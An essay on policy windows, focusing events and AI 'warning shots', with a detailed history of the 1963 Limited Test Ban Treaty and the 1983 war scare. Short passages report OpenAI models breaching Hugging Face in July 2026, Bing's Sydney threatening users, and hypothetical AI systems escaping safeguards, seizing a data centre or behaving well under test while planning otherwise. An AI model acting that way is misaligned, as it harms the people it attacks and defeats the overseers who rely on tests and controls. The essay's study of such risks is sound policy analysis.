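# Crisis windows in arms control and AI warning shots

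## What crisis windows and warning shots are

A crisis window is a short period, opened by a crisis, an accident or a near-disaster, in which governments can agree on things that were politically out of reach before. The standard example in arms control is the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which drove most nuclear testing underground by banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. American, British and Soviet negotiators began talks on a test ban in 1958 but still had no treaty four years later. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The three governments signed the treaty about nine months later.

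Fright alone cannot explain this, because other nuclear scares led to no agreement and some led to more weapons. The difference matters to people who expect advanced AI to become dangerous and hope that a "warning shot", an alarming but survivable event, will push governments to act in time. Such an event occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

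During the Cold War, from the late 1940s to about 1990, a bloc of countries led by the United States opposed one led by the Soviet Union. Both sides built thousands of nuclear weapons and exploded some in tests, mainly to find out whether new designs worked. Arms control was the practice of negotiating limits on the number and kinds of weapons each side could hold and on the tests it could carry out. The two sides remained rivals while they negotiated, and each had to consider what it would lose if the other cheated. Disagreements over verification (checking that the other side is keeping an agreement) could therefore delay a treaty for years, even when both governments wanted one.

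### Kingdon's three streams

Political scientists have a well-established explanation, drawn from domestic politics, for why long-stuck proposals suddenly pass. John Kingdon developed it from interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy, and published it in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes his theory as three separate "streams" of activity that can run in any order and only occasionally meet. Kingdon rejected the idea that policymaking follows a sequence in which a government notices a problem, officials draw up the options and a leader picks the best one. He took his approach from a 1972 model of decisions inside organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers often exist independently and combine unpredictably, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy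 adoption* (2026) explains.

In the problem stream, officials give serious attention to very few of the many problems they could consider. A problem's objective severity does not determine whether they pick it. A disaster can make a problem a higher priority, but it tends to hold attention only if it confirms a worry people already had.

Solutions come from the policy stream, which moves slowly. Researchers, officials and interest groups circulate proposals for years, and the proposals change along the way, a process Kingdon called "softening". A proposal that survives is technically workable, affordable, and acceptable to specialists and the public, and it has some chance with elected politicians. Because attention shifts much faster, advocates have to develop a solution in advance and then look for a problem to attach it to. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may rise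 and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists.

In the politics stream, leaders need a motive and an opportunity to act. A shift in the public mood sometimes supplies both, but often it takes a new government or a new majority in the legislature.

When all three coincide, a policy window opens, but most windows close before anyone uses them. *Policy Windows*, a short glossary entry, traces the image to the launch window of a space mission, since a crew that misses it must wait for the next alignment. Someone still has to join the three together. Kingdon calls these people "policy entrepreneurs", and Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, list what they do: they spot a need and choose a solution for it, take the personal or political risk of promoting it, and build a team around it.

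The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill shows the parts working together. When the tanker ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, Congress had long been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the spill broke the deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 followed, and greatly changed how the country prevents and responds to spills. The problem had become impossible to ignore because television showed oil-covered birds in a place Americans thought of as pristine. The policy stream already held legislation that Congress had failed to pass. Widespread public anger had changed the politics. There were also people to connect the problem, the policy and the politics. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) reports that environmental groups testified to Congress more often after the accident and named particular spills, while oil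 industry representatives testified less often and talked about spills in general.

However, a proposal that is ready when a crisis comes is not necessarily the right one. Birkland's other example is the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the September 11 attacks. The political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year later and reported in 2004, after the main laws were in place. Specialists had long known about weak airport screening and flimsy cockpit doors, and Congress did address those problems, but it also passed much else during the same window.

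Kingdon's account needs adjusting for treaties because it describes a single political system, the American federal government. A treaty needs favourable politics in at least two capitals at once, and a crisis that softens opinion in one may harden it in the other. Scholars have applied the framework in at least 65 countries, and Cairney and Zahariadis ask whether something so flexible can still identify causes. It is easy to find three streams behind any law after it has passed, so the crises that led nowhere are at least as informative as those that produced a law or treaty.

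### Focusing events, and why attention fades

Kingdon used "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that pushes an issue onto the agenda, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. In 1997, Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, narrowed the term to events a researcher could count. Under his definition, which Petridou and colleagues quote in full, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of greater future harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on an identifiable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

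Two details of this definition matter for AI. It covers events that only reveal a danger, so a near-disaster can qualify. Birkland also included the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. He looked for an event's effects over the two years after it.

Slow emergencies don't fit the idea of a focusing event well. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in the classic sense, despite its effect on Congress and the news. It was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and experts had expected something like it. When danger rises in small steps, people have time to get used to each one. This is called habituation, or "frog boiling" in the AI debate.

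People also have to interpret an event. Advocates of change typically argue that the disaster would not have happened, or would have been milder, "if only" the government had adopted their proposal. Others explain it differently. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that people blamed the 1999 Columbine school shooting on guns, video games, parents and school funding. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, both of which were within its powers. A single event often opens no window, and DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that windows come from accumulated experience of a problem. For example, people may dismiss one plane crash as a fluke but see a trend in two close together.

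Any attention an event wins will fade, and the economist Anthony Downs gave the classic description of how in 1972. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists his five stages: a period before the public notices the problem, alarmed discovery and enthusiasm, a realisation of what progress would cost, a gradual loss of interest, and a final stage in which the issue is out of view. Support weakens in the third stage. In the first weeks, everyone can agree that something must be done, but once a bill has a price, those who would pay begin to object, and the alarm is no longer fresh enough to override them. Birkland concludes that supporters of change have to move while the alarm lasts, whereas opponents need only slow things down until the costs become the topic. Laws and agencies created during the alarm can still outlive it, as the Oil Pollution Act did.

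### What AI writers mean by a warning shot

People who write about AI use "warning shot" loosely. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* distinguishes a broad sense, which covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern, from a narrow one, which requires disastrous consequences such as mass death. An AI system caught trying to escape its safeguards before it did any harm would be a warning shot only in the broad sense. The topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or comparably permanent ruin) by making people worry about the next catastrophe. It calls anything milder that raises concern, including a persuasive book, a "warning sign".

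Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses "warning shot" in a more technical sense, to mean an AI system seeking power in ways its designers did not intend while it is still weak enough for people to notice and correct it. A chatbot that states falsehoods does not qualify, because the behaviour that worries Carlsmith most, acting well under test while planning otherwise, requires a system that understands it is being tested.

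The broad sense of "warning shot" is useful for comparisons with nuclear history because the narrow sense would exclude the Cuban missile crisis, which killed very few people. A warning shot here means an event that makes an extreme future risk from AI vivid to the public or decision-makers without itself being an irreversible catastrophe.

Gwern Branwen, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, objects to the whole notion. He writes that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that people who say they will worry once they see one are saying only that they will be convinced by whatever convinces them. His example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users. A few people saw this as an early sign of something serious, Microsoft treated it as a bug to patch, and much of the internet took it as a joke. This is a good objection to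 any definition that makes the response part of the event. It still partly applies to the definition above, which requires someone to find the event vivid, but that definition doesn't require anyone to draw the right lesson or act on it.

Warning shots come in three kinds, and they fail in different ways.

The most obvious kind of warning shot is actual harm, such as an AI-designed pathogen or an AI-run attack on a power grid. But the damage an event does is only loosely related to the impression it makes on the public. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong, compares two earlier cyberattacks that involved no capable AI. One cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015 and drew little attention outside the security world. The other, in 2021, hit the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, but not the pipeline's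 controls. The company shut the pipeline as a result, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved.

A near miss does little or no harm but shows that harm was possible. AISafety.info's example is an AI system that tries to take over a data centre and is stopped. People can interpret such an event as evidence either that disaster was close or that the safeguards worked. Birkland notes that after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the industry presented the accident as a success for its backup systems.

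In a demonstration of capability, people see what an AI system can do without anything going wrong. The LessWrong essay describes a hypothetical drone whose AI-written software lets it beat ten drones running the best earlier software. Generals who watched that might well be alarmed, but many would want the software.

An event's effect depends on who sees it as well as on what happens. The public, government officials and the staff of AI companies may see different events, and a scare inside a laboratory or a classified programme may reach nobody else. Such a scare would fail Birkland's condition that the public and policymakers learn of an event at the same time, but it could still influence the few people who saw it, and sometimes that is enough. Oliver Guest's *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* points out that a safety agreement between AI developers might need only the developers' leaders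 to be convinced, while national regulation needs people in government and perhaps the public.

Guest's "risk awareness moment" is the point after which the relevant people are concerned enough about extreme AI risk to make extreme measures possible, "though not inevitable". A warning shot might cause this change in opinion, but so might books or a slow build-up of evidence. The moment is different from a policy window because worried leaders may still have no workable proposal, may decide that the benefits of AI are worth the risk, or may not trust a rival government to keep its side of a deal.

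### Four questions

Together, these ideas raise four questions about whether a warning shot will help, which also apply to the nuclear cases. Does the event happen, and does it happen early enough to help? Do people see it as a sign of the larger danger or as a one-off? Is a proposal ready? Do those in power act on the proposal before attention fades?

The LessWrong essay uses a longer checklist that fits under the same questions. Likelihood and timing belong to the first question. Whether the event is visceral, sudden, unexpected and attributed to AI bears on the second. The essay also lists whether a policy response is available, but leaves this out of its grading because it hardly depends on the event, which is why advocates can work on the third question in advance. The last criterion is backlash, meaning hostility to further AI development rather than enthusiasm for it. Backlash helps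 determine which way those in power will move, if they move.

The process stops if the answer to any of the four questions is no. If each step had an even chance of success, given success at the steps before it, the whole sequence would succeed one time in sixteen, though these numbers are only an illustration. Carlsmith's comparison with climate change shows that a warning can reach governments and gain scientific support without leading to an adequate response. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the subject reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than thirty years after that, the problem was still growing because many separate actors had reasons to carry on and some of them denied the evidence.

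## From the Cuban missile crisis to the 1963 test ban

When the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, American, British and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating over nuclear tests for four years, and a text close to the treaty they eventually signed had been proposed seven weeks earlier. The crisis therefore cannot explain what the treaty contains. It may explain why Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed in July 1963 to a limited ban that his negotiators had rejected the previous August, but several other things had changed by then.

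### Four years without a treaty

Public demand for a ban came from fear of fallout, the radioactive debris that explosions in the open air scatter over long distances. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, reached 15 megatons when its designers had expected about eight. Debris fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation contributed to one crew member's death. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three nuclear powers between 1953 and 1958.

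On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing if the United States and Britain did the same. President Eisenhower first wanted to know whether monitoring could detect violations, so scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Eisenhower then offered to suspend tests for a year. All three governments rushed to carry out some final tests, and talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes the resulting moratorium as a success that ended in failure, because it held for nearly three years under two presidents before it collapsed.

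Underground tests were the main obstacle to a ban. Distant instruments can detect explosions in the air, under water or in space, but an underground explosion can look much like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, which Soviet leaders regarded as a cover for spying. In January 1959 the Americans made the dispute worse by announcing that, according to data from their own underground tests, detection was harder than the Geneva scientists had believed. The claim was wrong, because Air Force analysts had overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that, as Burr and Montford report, several years passed before anyone found the mistake.

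A ban that left out underground tests would have avoided the problem, and in 1959 Eisenhower suggested to Khrushchev that they begin by banning tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev refused. One reason, according to James Goodby's *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, was that Moscow expected the United States and Britain to be better at testing underground. Goodby worked on the talks as an official of that agency.

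By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had nearly settled on a different compromise. A treaty would ban all tests except small underground ones, which a temporary halt would cover. Only the length of the halt and the number of inspections were left for the leaders to decide at a Paris summit in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the chance of a deal disappeared. Two and a half years before the Cuban missile crisis, a dangerous incident between the same governments had closed a window for the same treaty.

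The moratorium ended in the late summer of 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a confrontation over Berlin. Within weeks it set off a bomb of more than fifty megatons, the largest ever exploded. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded to the resumed tests in early September by proposing a ban on atmospheric tests alone, but Khrushchev refused. Kennedy then resumed testing too, first underground and, from April 1962, in the atmosphere. The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, the most in any year according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003).

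### The draft of August 1962

Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961, at Kennedy's request. It was tiny compared with the Pentagon or the State Department, but its director could advise the president directly and it employed most of the government's test-ban advocates. In the summer of 1962 its staff drafted a comprehensive test-ban treaty and a limited one. The committee of senior officials that reviewed the drafts spent most of its time on the comprehensive treaty's elaborate inspection procedures. The limited treaty was short, because the British thought the Soviets would accept only something very simple, and Goodby recalls that it "sailed through without much discussion". Hardly anyone expected Moscow to agree to it. The CIA was confident it could monitor a limited ban, but its director predicted that the Soviets would refuse.

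The Western delegations presented both texts in Geneva on 27 August 1962. Kennedy and Macmillan said they would accept either but preferred the comprehensive ban. Their preference was partly tactical, since British officials argued that a limited ban would become negotiable only if the public and the Soviets saw a full ban as a serious goal. The Soviet delegation immediately rejected both drafts, which left what Kingdon would call a ready-made policy without a willing partner.

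In private, the two sides were closer to agreement than this suggests. Kennedy's reply to Khrushchev's letter of 28 September predates the crisis, and it is the best evidence against any simple story in which fear produced the treaty. In the reply, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy wrote that the two governments seemed to agree about tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and that a treaty on these was "within striking distance". He wanted it finished by 1 January 1963. The main obstacle in early October was Khrushchev's condition that a five-year moratorium on underground explosions accompany the treaty. Kennedy answered that he could not justify sending the Senate a treaty that would fall apart if the underground talks failed.

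### What the crisis changed

Khrushchev had secretly stationed nuclear missiles in Cuba. *The nuclear revolution, social dissent, and the evolution of détente* (Wenger and Suri, 2000) traces the decision to Soviet weakness. An American build-up begun in late 1961 had exposed how far behind the Soviet Union was in nuclear weapons, and Khrushchev also had reason to fear another American attack on Cuba after the failed Bay of Pigs landing. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded the missiles' removal. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove them in return for a promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and a secret assurance about American missiles in Turkey.

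By then both leaders had seen how little control they had over events. On 27 October a Soviet missile crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and Khrushchev pointed out to Kennedy the next day that it could easily have been mistaken for a bomber. Unredacted (2010) describes a third incident that day, when the US Navy dropped small depth charges to force up a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. One sailor later said that the captain had ordered the torpedo armed, but others dispute this. Kennedy told his National Security Council in January that there might have been a nuclear war if the Soviets had had only an hour or two to react.

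Kennedy and Khrushchev both raised arms control in the letters that closed the crisis. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the State Department's official documentary history, quotes Khrushchev as wanting to continue exchanging views on banning nuclear weapons and Kennedy as hoping that "as we step back from danger" they could make real progress. The two had already been corresponding privately before the crisis, and Kennedy had written then that he was glad to continue, but their business was now more urgent. According to OpEdNews, Norman Cousins, an American editor and peace campaigner, also began carrying messages between them after seeing Kennedy in November.

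Accounts differ on how much the crisis changed Kennedy. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and later published a memoir of the test-ban negotiations, thought the effect was large. In a recollection in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016), he calls Kennedy a "steely cold warrior" who came out of the crisis more committed to arms control than any other president Seaborg had known. Wenger and Gerber (1999), in *John F. Kennedy and the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, say Kennedy pursued a test ban vigorously from his first days in office. The letter of early October supports their view that he already wanted one before the crisis. Seaborg may still be right that the crisis strengthened Kennedy's commitment, and it certainly improved his political position. His approval rating jumped, and opponents would have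 found it harder to call him soft for signing an agreement with Khrushchev, whom he had just forced to back down.

The hotline is the agreement that owes most to the crisis. Diplomatic messages had travelled so slowly in October that the Soviet government broadcast Khrushchev's final letter over the radio. Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, opened by explaining that he was answering the broadcast because the official text had not reached him. On 20 June 1963 American and Soviet representatives in Geneva signed a memorandum setting up a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. They chose written messages over a telephone to avoid errors of interpretation. The link fixed a problem that both leaders had just experienced, and it cost very little. It did not limit either side's weapons, so no inspections were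 needed.

### Why the comprehensive ban failed

After the crisis, Khrushchev first sought a comprehensive test ban. On 19 December he wrote to Kennedy that, now that the Cuban crisis was over, they could solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests, and he offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. His government had previously offered three, but had refused any inspections since late 1961.

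Khrushchev believed that he was accepting an American proposal. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had talked informally with Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. Afterward, the Soviets thought Washington would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and his aide at the meetings confirmed it. Dean had also said that only two of them needed to be in areas without earthquakes, a possible source of the smaller number.

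In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, a reply dated 28 December, Kennedy (1963) welcomed the principle of inspection but corrected the figure, noting that the United States had already come down from a demand for between twelve and twenty inspections. The two men also discussed unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes". Khrushchev had offered three sites, and Kennedy objected that they lay outside the main earthquake zones. On 7 January Khrushchev agreed to move two of them, but he would not raise the number of inspections.

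Talks in New York that month went badly. The Soviet delegates apparently had orders to discuss only the number of inspections, while the Americans and British wanted to settle how an inspection would work, hoping that thorough inspections would let them accept fewer. The talks ended at the end of January. By spring the Americans had lowered their figure to seven, while the Soviet figure was three, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five.

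The gap of only four inspections a year reflected a larger disagreement, which Kennedy and Macmillan described in a joint letter to Khrushchev in April, reproduced in Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Khrushchev held that everything else would be easy once the two sides agreed on a quota, whereas the Western leaders would not fix a quota until they knew what the inspectors could do.

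Both leaders also had to consider opinion at home. Goodby thinks Kennedy was right to believe that the Senate would never approve a full ban with two or three inspections when his government had recently asked for twenty. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, opposed any treaty that did not allow tests too small to detect. Khrushchev had made his offer at some risk to his standing with the Soviet military and the ruling Politburo, and he felt cheated when it failed. Burr and Montford note that he wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, a further reason to limit inspections that he could hardly have given at the time.

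The October crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev want a test ban more and even brought a Soviet concession on inspection, but it did not remove the obstacles to a comprehensive treaty. Underground explosions were still hard to distinguish from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union still had something to hide. The attempt at a comprehensive treaty failed in the first three months after the crisis, when its chances were best.

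### From deadlock to signature

Macmillan restarted the process on 16 March 1963 with a letter urging Kennedy to join him in a new approach to Khrushchev, perhaps through special envoys. The State Department was unenthusiastic. Secretary of State Dean Rusk preferred an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons to other countries. Llewellyn Thompson, his chief adviser on Soviet affairs, argued that Khrushchev was too preoccupied with his quarrel with China to take a test ban seriously. Kennedy's first answer followed their advice and disappointed the British. Macmillan wrote again, the two leaders spoke by telephone on 11 April, and four days later they sent the joint letter offering to send senior representatives to Moscow.

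Khrushchev received it on 24 April and spent most of the meeting complaining about New York. Thompson concluded the same day that Khrushchev would not change his position. Six months after the crisis, an observer would probably have considered it another scare that produced no agreement. On 8 May, however, Khrushchev replied with more complaints but accepted the envoys.

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy called for a new attitude towards the Soviet Union, announced the Moscow talks and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. His arms control agency had recommended such a pause twice in 1962. Khrushchev told Western visitors that the speech was the best by an American president since Roosevelt. That month American sensors picked up what may have been a Soviet atmospheric test. Thompson wanted a public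 statement, but Kennedy followed Macmillan's advice to stay silent. If he had accused Moscow of testing, the talks might have collapsed, as the 1960 summit had.

On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev said he could accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. For the first time he did not ask for a moratorium on underground tests, the condition that had blocked agreement the previous October.

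The talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, with Averell Harriman representing the United States and Lord Hailsham Britain. Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections at the first meeting. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes Harriman's report that there was "obviously no use arguing point", and he and Hailsham turned to the limited ban. The Soviets accepted the August 1962 draft except for two clauses, one that would have let the parties approve peaceful nuclear explosions in the three environments and one that let a country leave the treaty. Two days later the Americans gave up the first in exchange for keeping the second. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but he did not make the test ban depend on it. The proposed pact alarmed West Germany because it might raise the status of East Germany.

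The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July, and the three governments signed it on 5 August. ADST (2016), which collects the oral histories of American diplomats, attributes the speed to the long deliberations beforehand.

The *Limited Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a brief text reproduced by Teaching American History, bans its parties from carrying out any nuclear explosion, whether or not it is a weapon test, in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. Underground explosions are legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the country's own borders. Any amendment needs a majority that includes all three original parties, which gives each of them a veto. The treaty has no end date, but a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty provides for no inspectors or monitoring body, so each country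 relies on its own instruments.

Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963*, a Cambridge thesis on the ratification campaign, reports that he told aides this would be almost a miracle. The military worried him most. On 9 July General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told the National Security Council that the chiefs individually considered a limited ban contrary to the national interest. Kennedy won their endorsement by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. He also invited senators to the signing in Moscow, and campaigners who had warned about fallout for years helped build public support. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

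### Other explanations for the treaty

Fear of fallout explains the treaty's scope very well. The treaty banned the tests that contaminated other people's milk and allowed those that did not, and its preamble mentions contamination. The museum's account quotes the arms control scholars Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, who call the ban a direct response to public and scientific concern about environmental damage. But people had worried about fallout since 1954, and both governments still resumed atmospheric tests in 1961 and 1962. Fear of fallout created steady pressure for some sort of ban, but it does not explain why Khrushchev dropped his condition in the summer of 1963.

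By then both sides had also finished large series of tests. The American series in the Pacific ended on 3 November 1962, days after the crisis. Carl Kaysen, of the National Security Council staff, told Kennedy that the results were moderately important and unlikely to affect the strategic balance. A government that has just completed its tests gives up less by stopping, as the rush to test before the 1958 moratorium had already shown. Both sides gave up even less because the ban let them continue testing underground.

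The Soviet rivalry with China fits the timing best. By 1963 the former allies were openly competing to lead world communism, and China was determined to build its own bomb. The Wilson Center notes that Khrushchev scheduled the test-ban talks for mid-July, when a high-level Chinese delegation was in Moscow. Harriman cabled on 18 July that Khrushchev cared most about this struggle and hoped to isolate China as the one country refusing to join a popular treaty. But Harriman was guessing at Khrushchev's motives, and in March Thompson had cited the same rivalry to predict that Khrushchev would not negotiate at all. The rivalry probably did more to make a deal attractive once the breach was beyond repair, because a treaty with the Americans could then do little further damage to relations with China.

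Wenger and Suri see a broader interest shared by the superpowers. Neither wanted China or West Germany to have nuclear weapons, and both had begun to accept the division of Europe. The crisis strengthened this interest by showing how hard a confrontation was to control even with only two nuclear powers involved. It also encouraged France, West Germany and China to act more independently, which gave Washington and Moscow another reason to deal with each other directly.

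Macmillan's pressure is better seen as part of how the crisis led to the test ban than as a separate explanation for it. He had wanted a ban for years before the crisis, and in the spring of 1963 he and the arms control agency kept raising it with Kennedy, whose other advisers had different priorities. Goodby believes that without either of them the decision would probably have been delayed until Kennedy's expected second term, which never came. Goodby worked for the agency, so he is not a neutral witness, but the March correspondence, in which Kennedy first took the State Department's side, supports his account.

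This sequence suggests that the crisis played an important but limited part in the treaty. Khrushchev linked Cuba to his December offer, and Goodby, who was well placed to see other causes, writes that historians generally regard the crisis as the main reason for Khrushchev's renewed interest in a ban. But negotiations over that offer broke down. The treaty followed about six months later, after Macmillan's intervention, Kennedy's speech and the worsening of the dispute with China. It was a limited ban that officials had drafted as a fallback before anyone knew about the missiles. The documents do not show whether, without the crisis, the leaders would have reached the limited ban anyway, as Kennedy hoped in early October, or Khrushchev would have held to his moratorium indefinitely.

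### Latin America's nuclear-free zone

The crisis also helped produce an agreement among countries that had no nuclear weapons. Brazil had suggested at the United Nations in September 1962 that Latin America become a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and the discovery of the missiles the next month showed its neighbours that a superpower's weapons could make their region a target. The idea also came up in the Kennedy–Khrushchev correspondence, according to the index to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume VI*. In April 1963 the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico declared that they would work for a regional treaty.

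Mexico led the negotiations, and governments signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco on 14 February 1967. Its members may not make, test or acquire nuclear weapons, or allow another country to station them on their territory, as Cuba had done. Separate protocols commit the nuclear powers to respect the zone. Here too the proposal came before the crisis, but more than four years passed between Brazil's suggestion and the signing. Cuba did not sign until the 1990s and ratified the treaty only in 2002.

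### What the treaty left alone

The test ban achieved its most visible aim, ending atmospheric tests by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. More than a hundred other countries signed. France and China refused, regarding the treaty as hypocritical because the three powers had already done their testing. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, while France conducted 50 in the South Pacific.

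Weapons development barely slowed. American officials began preparing larger underground tests in August 1963, before the Senate had voted on the treaty, and underground testing was routine for the next three decades. Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty also weakened the public pressure that might have produced a comprehensive ban, because it removed the part of the arms race that people could see and that made them fear for their children's health. Governments did not complete a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

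Kennedy had hoped the test ban would do more to limit proliferation. In March 1963 he had warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The actual number was far lower, but the treaty was only partly responsible because it permitted underground tests. It made testing more expensive for newcomers and gave negotiators a precedent for the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

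Mastny (2008), in *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty: a missed opportunity for Détente?*, asks whether the treaty could have led to a wider settlement. The Cambridge thesis largely concludes that it could have. It describes a "Summer of Peace" in which hawks as well as doves thought the Cold War might be ending, until Kennedy's assassination in November 1963 interrupted his efforts. Wenger and Suri are more doubtful, because the understanding rested on compromises that allies and many citizens disliked. Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, so within fifteen months of the signing neither leader from the missile crisis was in office.

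The treaty, which the crisis had helped to bring about, did not limit the number of missiles, and the Soviet Union built many more. In October 1962 it had a few dozen intercontinental missiles, while the United States had well over a hundred. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more than the United States. According to a well-known account, Kuznetsov, the diplomat involved in the confusion over inspections, told an American official soon after the crisis that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The crisis was not the only cause of the build-up. Khrushchev had sent missiles to Cuba because he was already behind, and some of the new designs were in development before he did so. But the humiliation gave his successors a strong argument for catching up.

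## The 1983 war scare and the slow road to the 1987 missile treaty

The test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis by nine months. Relations between the superpowers next became that tense in the autumn of 1983, and the first result was the collapse of their arms talks. The treaty that came out of those talks took another four years.

The immediate dispute was over missiles in Europe. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit any Western European capital but could not reach the United States. In December 1979 NATO, the American-led alliance, adopted a two-track response in which it would negotiate, but would deploy new American missiles if it had no agreement after four years. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, NATO planned to deploy 108 launchers for the Pershing II, a fast ballistic missile, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles.

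Talks on these intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) began in Geneva in November 1981. President Reagan proposed that both sides go to zero, with NATO canceling its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. ADST's *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016) recounts that the Soviets wanted to block the Pershing IIs without giving up the SS-20s. In the summer of 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately sketched a compromise during a walk in the mountains near Geneva, but neither government accepted it. Reagan's proposal was close to what the two sides signed in 1987, although many people thought he had chosen zero because Moscow was sure to refuse. As with the test ban, a proposal had been made before the crisis.

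### The autumn of 1983

On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. That month, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East German security chief that Soviet authorities had been convinced the airliner was a spy plane. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) quotes the conversation from East German files.

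On 26 September a new Soviet satellite system, which could give at most 25 minutes' warning, reported a mass launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, immediately judged the alarm to be false, and the General Staff in Moscow accepted his judgement. The satellites had probably registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s.

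In late October a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, and two days later American troops invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada to remove a Marxist government. NATO then held Able Archer 83, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes, first on Eastern European cities and then on a much larger scale. Headquarters staff exchanged messages, but there were no large troop movements. According to a British report quoted by the Office of the Historian, the 1983 exercise used new message formats and, unlike earlier ones, simulated each stage of alert from normal readiness upwards. Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs stayed out of the exercise so Moscow would see it was only a rehearsal.

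Accounts disagree even on the dates of the Able Archer 83 exercise. Some say it ran from 2 to 11 November, while others usually give 7 to 11 November. In Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017), the researcher Nate Jones cites an Air Force after-action report to dispute the longer dates.

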